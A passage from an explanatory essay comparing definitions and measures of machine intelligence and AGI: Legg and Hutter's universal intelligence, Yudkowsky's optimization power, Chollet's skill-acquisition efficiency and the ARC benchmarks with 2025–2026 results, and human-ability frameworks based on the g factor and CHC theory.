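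Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". One can fairly reply that nobody would choose the machines they use in their argument, which they call unnatural. But they also report that a notable attempt to identify the natural machines failed. Requiring a machine to be close to some standard one doesn't help much either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

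Researchers have had more success repairing AIXI than repairing the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews the theory, accepts that AIXI can fail to reach optimal behaviour if it starts with bad weights, and suggests making it explore more. One way is to have it pick an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and act for a while as if that environment were real. However, an agent that explores thoroughly will sometimes do things it has good reason to think are dangerous. Even if the agent is improved, someone still has to choose the weights used to score it.

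The problem extends beyond this formula. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proves that, on a broad formal definition of AGI, a system can be general only relative to some distribution of tasks, and a very small change to that distribution can be enough to make it no longer general. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

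I think that complaint is right for the purposes of AI risk. Occam's razor is about which explanation to believe, and it gives no reason to care more about success in simple environments. Environments that short programs can describe contribute by far the most to the sum, whereas describing an electricity grid or a stock market would take a very long program.

Nobody can calculate the score. Being sure of K for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right result. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't have to be a test. For example, a random sequence has no pattern at all. Nobody can check for every pattern, but defining randomness as passing some list of tests would be worse, because people could construct patterned sequences that passed. They suggest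 estimating an agent's score by testing the agent in a large sample of computer-generated environments. Legg and Veness took up this task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

MIRI's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" comes from Yudkowsky's blog posts of October 2008. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he starts with how small a target an agent hits. He counts the possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. This gives the probability that a random pick would have done at least as well. Optimization power, measured in bits, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability.

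Suppose a delivery driver has 1,024 possible routes and picks the fourth shortest. A random choice would do at least as well one time in 256, so the driver's optimization power is 8 bits. Finding the shortest route would take 10 bits. The figure doesn't depend on how much the outcome matters. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes only one bit, because a random setting would be right half the time.

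In reply to a reader, Yudkowsky said that optimization power, measured in bits, is not enough for intelligence. His definition includes "cross-domain" because a chess engine has a great deal of optimization power in chess and almost none anywhere else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while people can learn to build both.

The definition includes the word "efficient" because of natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings but took billions of years and a vast number of trials. According to a summary of his next post, in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into building the system. Dividing by that earlier optimization matters a good deal when the system is a worm.

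Yudkowsky soon admitted that the division was crude. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, posted two days after the first piece, he compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computer operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one and took only twice as many operations. He suggested that he might have to settle for saying which of two minds does better with the same resources, without giving either a number.

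Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. This seems right about rats, but it is awkward for machines, because a program that finds an answer by trying every possibility gets as much credit as one that finds it immediately, provided both answer in time.

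Counting bits can rate an easy task above a hard one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. This is much harder, but success counts as fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

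Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern immediately, and that it would be the harder of the two for an agent guessing blindly. This answer is consistent, but it means that optimization power measures how rare a good result is, not how hard it is to find. The figure also depends on what would have happened without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals including his, begins by assuming a default distribution over outcomes, which somebody has to choose, much as they would a reference machine.

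### Objections to measuring intelligence by results

A definition of intelligence based only on results leaves out how the agent works internally. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, partly because it tests only behaviour. A machine might pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table, and few people would call that intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to any test of behaviour alone, including theirs, but they consider an agent intelligent if it performs well in a wide range of environments, however it works internally.

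Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do over a large enough number of initial steps. A table that does no reasoning could therefore be almost perfectly intelligent by this measure. This doesn't undermine the measure as a practical guide, because the table would be too big to build and filling it in would require knowing AIXI's choices.

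Still, it shows that the formula gives an agent credit for thinking done by somebody else. Yudkowsky's definition handles this better because, at least in principle, it gives less credit for optimization done before the agent was switched on. Nearly all the optimization in a lookup table is of this kind.

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding objects more directly to arguments about AI risk. The essay replies to Lukas Gloor, who used Legg and Hutter's definition and reasoned that the agents best at achieving goals are the most likely to shape the future. Vinding answers that the ability to achieve goals involves much more than the ability to think. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already work at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency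 that physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double that efficiency only once or twice.

Problems arise when a writer switches between using "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and using it to mean the ability to achieve goals. Under the second meaning, anything that helps people achieve their goals makes them more intelligent by definition, including a better steam engine. This usage is harmless if it is consistent. But someone who shows that AI is getting better at cognitive tasks, and then concludes that it will get better at achieving goals of every kind, has assumed what they needed to show. Vinding adds that decades of exponential growth in computing power had not made economies grow faster.

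The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, asking what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein but is no more intelligent than before.

Legg and Hutter's formula handles these cases better than their one-sentence definition does. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, while cars, steam engines and bank accounts are parts of environments. The score already covers every environment, with and without these things, so buying a car does not change the agent's score.

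Knowing the password raises the idiot's score only slightly. It helps only in environments where that password opens something, and a program for such an environment has to contain the password. Twelve random letters take about 56 bits, so these environments get very little weight. Einstein's ability to work out how unfamiliar things behave helps in almost every environment.

Gloor could also reply that people who worry about the future should care about total power to achieve goals, wherever it comes from. I agree, but that reply gives up the step that Vinding was attacking. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, is about machines that get better at designing machines. Whether they would also get better at everything else depends on how often people are limited by thinking rather than by energy, materials or the time an experiment takes, and neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor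 Yudkowsky's can settle that.

### Where the worm and the chess engine score

Every agent scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's measure, and so would a stone. The measure sums performance across all environments that a program can describe, and some of these give a reward whatever the agent does.

A computer worm would score little higher. It follows a fixed routine, so it earns a reward only in environments where that routine works. Stuxnet, for example, succeeds only in environments that contain particular Siemens industrial controllers and versions of Microsoft Windows with the flaws it exploits. Describing such an environment takes a very long program, so its weight is tiny. Elsewhere, Stuxnet would do about as well as an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter put such agents at the bottom of their scale, above only agents that are trying to fail.

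They write that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is "very low" because chess is a complex environment with little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They had said much the same to a magazine, The World of Intelligence (2005). If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program. The learner keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has worked best in the current situation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess against a competent child, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, such as that pressing a certain button always brings a reward.

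Yudkowsky's definition also ranks the worm and the chess engine low, but only when applied in full. By optimization power alone, both look impressive. Identical copies of a worm would be very unlikely to appear by chance on computers all over the world. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so always finding the single best one takes around 5 bits of optimization per move, or 200 bits in a 40-move game. Using optimization power alone would overrate both programs, much as the comparison between worms and cockroaches did.

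These programs rate lower on the rest of the definition, because each works in only one domain and people did most of the optimization in advance, above all in Stuxnet's case. Yudkowsky also wanted a definition of intelligence to count creative shortcuts. He pointed out that in real life one could win at chess by taking the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent, and a chess engine can do neither. He also thought that nothing should count as highly intelligent if it could not build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to build one.

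The definition behind much early AI-safety writing places worms and chess engines on the same scale as people, with no threshold that an agent must cross to count as generally intelligent. It doesn't support the idea that worms or chess engines come close to human reasoning. But a critic who thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it will object to the shared scale, however low the worm scores.

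The measure can't currently show how far below people the worm ranks. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments but found it hard to say how humans would do in more complex ones, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They thought a person's score might not be that high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms.

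## General intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent gets full credit for its results even if someone else worked out the solutions in advance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition meant to prevent this. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to its starting knowledge and its experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up better at them is more intelligent. Chollet offers this as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition.

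### How skill can be bought

Chollet argues that skill at a task doesn't show how intelligent a machine is, because its makers can supply the skill themselves, for example by building in the knowledge the task requires. Suppose an engineer solves a question from an IQ test and writes a program that carries out the solution. The engineer has shown intelligence, but the program has shown no more of it than paper does when someone writes a proof on it.

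Skill can also come from extensive practice. A program could store a good move for each of an enormous number of video game situations, then look up the closest match as it plays. With unlimited training data, this would be enough to master the game, although the program could hardly cope with situations unlike those it had stored. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

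People are easily misled about a machine's intelligence because inferring intelligence from skill works for other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used more general abilities to learn it. In the 1970s many researchers assumed that a machine would need those abilities too. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involved planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Good's 1976 remark about Grandmaster chess seems to rest on the same assumption. Deep Blue won by searching through moves, with very little of what Newell had listed.

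### The parts of the measure

Chollet's measure applies only to a chosen set of tasks and the value placed on each. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how intelligent something is across all possible tasks, since even people are specialised. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route around a small number of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore proposes to measure machines on tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for dogs, flies and robots. He accepts that the choice of tasks is subjective.

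The measure also depends on how far a task goes beyond what the learner practised, which Chollet calls generalization difficulty. Suppose a learner has to label points on a line as true or false, and sees in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. A task has no generalization difficulty if the simplest program that does perfectly in training also does well afterwards. Chollet admits that this may look odd to anyone who believes in Occam's razor, but he replies that preparing for surprises takes extra information, which the simplest rule leaves out.

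The formula, slightly simplified, is:

I = the average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)], where the sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to the required skill

- ω is the value of the task, and θ is the skill required at it.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a particular course of training.
- GD is the generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, after allowing for what the system knew at the start.
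- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains, also from 0 to 1.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, measured on the same scale as P.

Each task therefore contributes roughly skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. The table applies this formula to four imaginary learners that all score 80 percent on one task. The task value is 1 in each case, and each learner is certain to succeed.

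| Learner | Examples seen | GD | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Slow | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 0.0013 |
| Quick, with needless repetition | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Prepared in advance | 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The quick learner gets 0.03 of the solution from each of its ten examples. Each of the slow learner's 10,000 examples offers just as much, but it absorbs so little that the same information is still new to it the next time. The formula counts that information every time, so the slow learner's score is about 600 times lower. The third learner also sees 10,000 examples, but it masters the task after ten, and the formula doesn't count the other 9,990 because they contain nothing new to it. The fourth needs only ten examples because its makers built in nine tenths of the answer, and its score is about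 a nineteenth of the quick learner's. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to efficiency unless we also know what the learner knew beforehand and how much each example could have taught it.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. But the choice of reference machine should matter less here, because Chollet uses lengths only in ratios. If a solution takes a million bits to write down, an extra hundred barely changes the fraction of it that the system already knew.

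More strangely, a system gets almost no credit for a task it can already do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, and it matters for AI risk because a machine that already had every skill it needed to cause a disaster would be dangerous even if it learned new ones badly.

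### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has a red shape some distance from a blue one, and in the second grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, choosing its size and the colour of every square. An answer fails if any square is wrong, though the original rules allowed three attempts.

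The original set had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each has its own rule, to make it hard to prepare by practising. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. They assume only that the solver knows that objects hold together and persist, knows that some things pursue goals, and understands basic number and geometry. Some psychologists think people are born with these kinds of knowledge.

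ARC has had three versions. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. This second version keeps the grids but is harder for machines. At least two members of the general public solved each puzzle in it without training.

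ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive reasoning and this one as a test of adapting on the fly. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because it measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes. As a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

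### Results from 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 no system scored above 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2 percent, according to the company IntuitionLabs. But The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, in the spring of 2026.

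Part of the reason was how the test was run. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at these games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game with OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

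Results for GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning as OpenAI had suggested. The latest scores, from 4 December 2026, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Test | System | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
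|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | any | 5% at most | not applicable |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | not applicable |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | under 1% | none given |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |
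| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest for much smaller systems, which must work offline on limited hardware. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 percent in 2025. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Three other teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, but no one has yet claimed the grand prize for that test.

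The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember why they made their last move, while the standard harness deletes everything the model did not write down. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result without the adapter. Most of the shortfall therefore came from lost memory, not from an inability to work out the games. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

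The harness lends some support to Kriuk's (2026) argument in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that larger models cover more tasks but still depend on people to choose prompts and settings, so that the human "has been moved, not removed". It was OpenAI's staff who found that the memory settings mattered. But they did not have to adjust the settings for each new game, and the model worked out the rules of each one by itself.

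The number of actions is the more informative result. In its adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize wrongly expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, because they would need much more exploration. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, or fewer.

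ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra meets this standard. It warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) repeats the warning in a wider comparison of Astra with proposed tests of AGI. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

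### Adaptation with limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang put adaptation at the centre of intelligence long before Chollet did. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. On this definition, a system has to cope with unexpected problems using the time and computing power available. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would not qualify, because it is assumed to have unlimited computing power.

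Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) also understands intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". The comparison fits because scientists have to learn things nobody can teach them, and every experiment uses time and money they could have spent on another.

Playing ARC-AGI-3 resembles this work on a small scale. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry whose agents test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then record which guesses they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a separate set-up where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, to handle combat and moving patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened.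 But these games always have a solution, while a scientist often has to decide what is worth investigating.

### Whether the cost of training should count

Musser reports an objection from Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

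Chollet's formula doesn't support Bach's complaint about computing power, because it counts only information. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as things one might add for particular purposes. Wang's definition, however, includes computing power from the start, and on that basis the brain is still well ahead. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players around $13 for each game they attempted, and estimates that the energy their brains used was worth less than a tenth of a cent per game.

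The complaint about data is harder to assess. Some small systems show that a machine can make progress on the grid puzzles without training on internet text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a small fraction of a cent each. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that reached 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These systems are much closer to what Bach wants than Astra is, but they score far lower than the best large models, and people built them with this kind of puzzle in mind. That preparation,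 which Chollet's formula would count as priors, partly explains their low cost.

The argument for counting Astra's training is that practice can look like quick learning. If a company trained a model on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the model might pick up a new one in a few moves for the same reason that the fourth learner in the table needed only ten examples. Private test games make this harder but don't rule it out, because a company can still invent similar ones. In 2019 Chollet wanted to exclude systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A model trained on much of the internet seems to break that rule.

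People also bring a great deal of preparation to a new task. An adult who learns a card game in an evening has had decades of practice at following rules and reading opponents, but we call that person a quick learner without accounting for that practice. The players who tested ARC-AGI-3 were presumably mostly adults too, and many must have played video games before. Still, they had read only a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train a large model.

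Chollet's formula offers a sensible compromise by counting prior knowledge only to the extent that it helps with the new task. When a model learns a maze game, what it already knows about mazes counts against its efficiency, but what it has read about medieval France hardly does. The cost of training and the amount of text are irrelevant, but heavy practice on similar games would matter a lot. Nobody can say exactly how efficient Astra is without knowing how much of that practice it had.

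It also matters which system we are judging. In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the process that trains a neural network on a game, and the finished network is only its product. That fitted the game-playing programs of 2019 well, but it fits current models less well because they keep learning after training. Frieder's agents did not change any of the model's internal settings while playing the test games, and everything they learned about a game was in their working text and files. As Bach says, the training process learned slowly by human standards, but the model it produced can learn quickly.

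For arguments about AI risk, the finished model matters more than the training process. Someone worried about what a machine might do next wants to know how fast it can pick up a skill it lacks, and the amount of training it has already had does not slow it down. Bach's objection still applies to tasks that have little in common with the training data. If a model needed vast quantities of examples for each of those, it would be a poor learner on the tasks that matter most under Chollet's definition. The ARC games are some evidence that models don't need so many examples, but the evidence is narrow, since the games deliberately use only simple ideas about objects, goals, numbers and space.

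### The worm and the chess engine

Stuxnet scores close to zero on this measure. Everything it could do was in its code from the start, so its priors were as high as they could be, no generalization difficulty was left, and it learned nothing from the thousands of computers it entered. Chollet says that general intelligence is a matter of degree, so he does not need a sharp line between minds and machines to exclude worms from even its lowest levels. Yampolskiy calls viruses "very low capability" AIs, which would be too generous if capability meant the ability to learn.

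The chess engine does no better, even though it can beat any human. Deep Blue is Chollet's own example of a system that consists entirely of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, is a slightly harder case because it taught itself to play by practising. Its training process acquired new skills and deserves some credit, though it needed enormous amounts of practice and, when Chollet was writing, had not been applied outside board games. A finished engine that no longer learns is only the product of such a process, and its strength at chess shows how well the process worked on chess.

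## General intelligence as the human range of abilities

Chollet's measure scores a system on how quickly it learns, with almost no credit for what it can already do. Other definitions measure a machine's general intelligence by how many human abilities it shares. These definitions draw on more than a century of mental testing, and much of the public argument about whether AGI has arrived is based on them.

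### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and mathematics. He suggested that every mental test draws partly on one factor common to all tests, which he called g, and partly on something specific to that test.

A test's loading is its correlation with g. A loading of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. If two tests share nothing but g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7. People who are one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average in vocabulary will, on average, be 0.8 of a standard deviation above average in g. Only 0.7 of that advantage carries over to arithmetic, where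 they should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of a standard deviation above average.

| Pair of tests | Loadings | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and shape puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and shape puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

Nobody can observe g directly, so psychologists infer each test's loading on it from the correlations between tests. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8.

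Three tests will nearly always fit this pattern, so checking it requires a fourth. A fourth test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if the pattern holds, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.168 each time. When real tests fail this check, some of them share something besides g. For example, two tests that both use shapes may correlate more strongly than their loadings predict. Even a perfect fit would not settle whether g is a single capacity.

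All these figures describe differences between people. If everyone understood speech equally well, scores on a speech test would not vary, so the test could not correlate with anything and would have no loading on g, even though understanding speech would still be a large part of human intelligence. For an individual, g supports only predictions, such as that someone with an excellent vocabulary is probably better than average at arithmetic, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

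A single machine's score doesn't support that prediction. A program that looks words up in a dictionary could get top marks for vocabulary but be unable to add. Someone who concludes from an IQ test that a chatbot has an IQ of 130 is assuming that its abilities go together as a person's do, which the test cannot show.

### A profile of human abilities

Researchers who want a human standard for machines therefore tend to use a list of abilities. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks. The best-known list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). The theory has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

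*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory. Six of them are smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, physical skill, physical speed and specialised knowledge. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues left out those six and built a test for machines from the rest. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's thirty-three authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI.

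The test has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. Each domain is divided into parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a set of examples counts for 4 percent of the total, deduction and understanding what other people know count for 2 percent each, and planning and adapting to feedback count for 1 percent each.

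| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that has to meet several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
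| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Notice what is odd in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These profiles are very unlike a person's. GPT-4 got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning. Knowledge and reasoning tend to go together in people, so anyone who judged GPT-4's reasoning by its knowledge would have greatly overestimated it.

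Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a model has to learn the context again in every interaction. Developers get around the problem by giving the model a very long text to work from or by letting it search through documents. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. This seems a little harsh, since people also rely on notebooks and diaries, though someone who loses a notebook still remembers much of what was in it.

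The total can hide a weakness of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to store anything. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison fits badly with adding up points, because a car without a fuel pump doesn't run at all.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. The method raises each domain's score to a chosen power, averages the results and then undoes the power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, which is 57 percent for GPT-5. A power of 0.5 penalises uneven profiles more heavily and lowers GPT-5's score to 49 percent. As the power approaches zero, so does GPT-5's score, because it scores zero in one domain.

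The strictest version would exclude some people. A person with profound amnesia would also get zero for storage, and a blind person would lose 10 points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory. Few would say that either lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so many well-educated adults presumably fall short.

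They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and the choice can greatly affect a system's score. They leave out physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. On that scale, a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score no more than 50 percent.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent score was for GPT-5, which was a year old by then, so it did not measure the state of AI at that time.

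### Levels, faculties and jobs

Google DeepMind has also proposed human standards. Aguilera Briones notes that in its Levels of AGI grid, the usual meaning of AGI corresponds to general systems at the "Competent" level. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, approve of treating AGI as a path with several stages and of preferring open-ended tasks to neat tests, but they object that the grid doesn't specify which tasks should count or how to sample them.

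In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, gave a fuller answer. Their framework has ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition (Kahn 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). It compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, the system would have to match the median person on all ten. Existing tests were weak for five of the faculties, so DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests.

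DeepMind's two standards can give different results for the same system. A system that outperformed most skilled professionals at most cognitive tasks, but remembered nothing from one day to the next, could be rated Competent or better on the grid. It would fail the newer test because the median adult can remember things from the day before.

OpenAI's charter sets a standard based on work rather than abilities. The standard, outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", is close to what a worker or an employer would notice, but "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose wages. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that an AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" if it does a job well enough for an employer to hire it without realising it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI", which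 would arrive once an AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

An economic standard also shifts as machines improve. Firms once paid clerks to do arithmetic, but almost nobody earns a living that way now because calculators made it cheap. If AI makes other kinds of work cheap, they too will stop being valuable, and "most economically valuable work" will refer only to the work that remains expensive.

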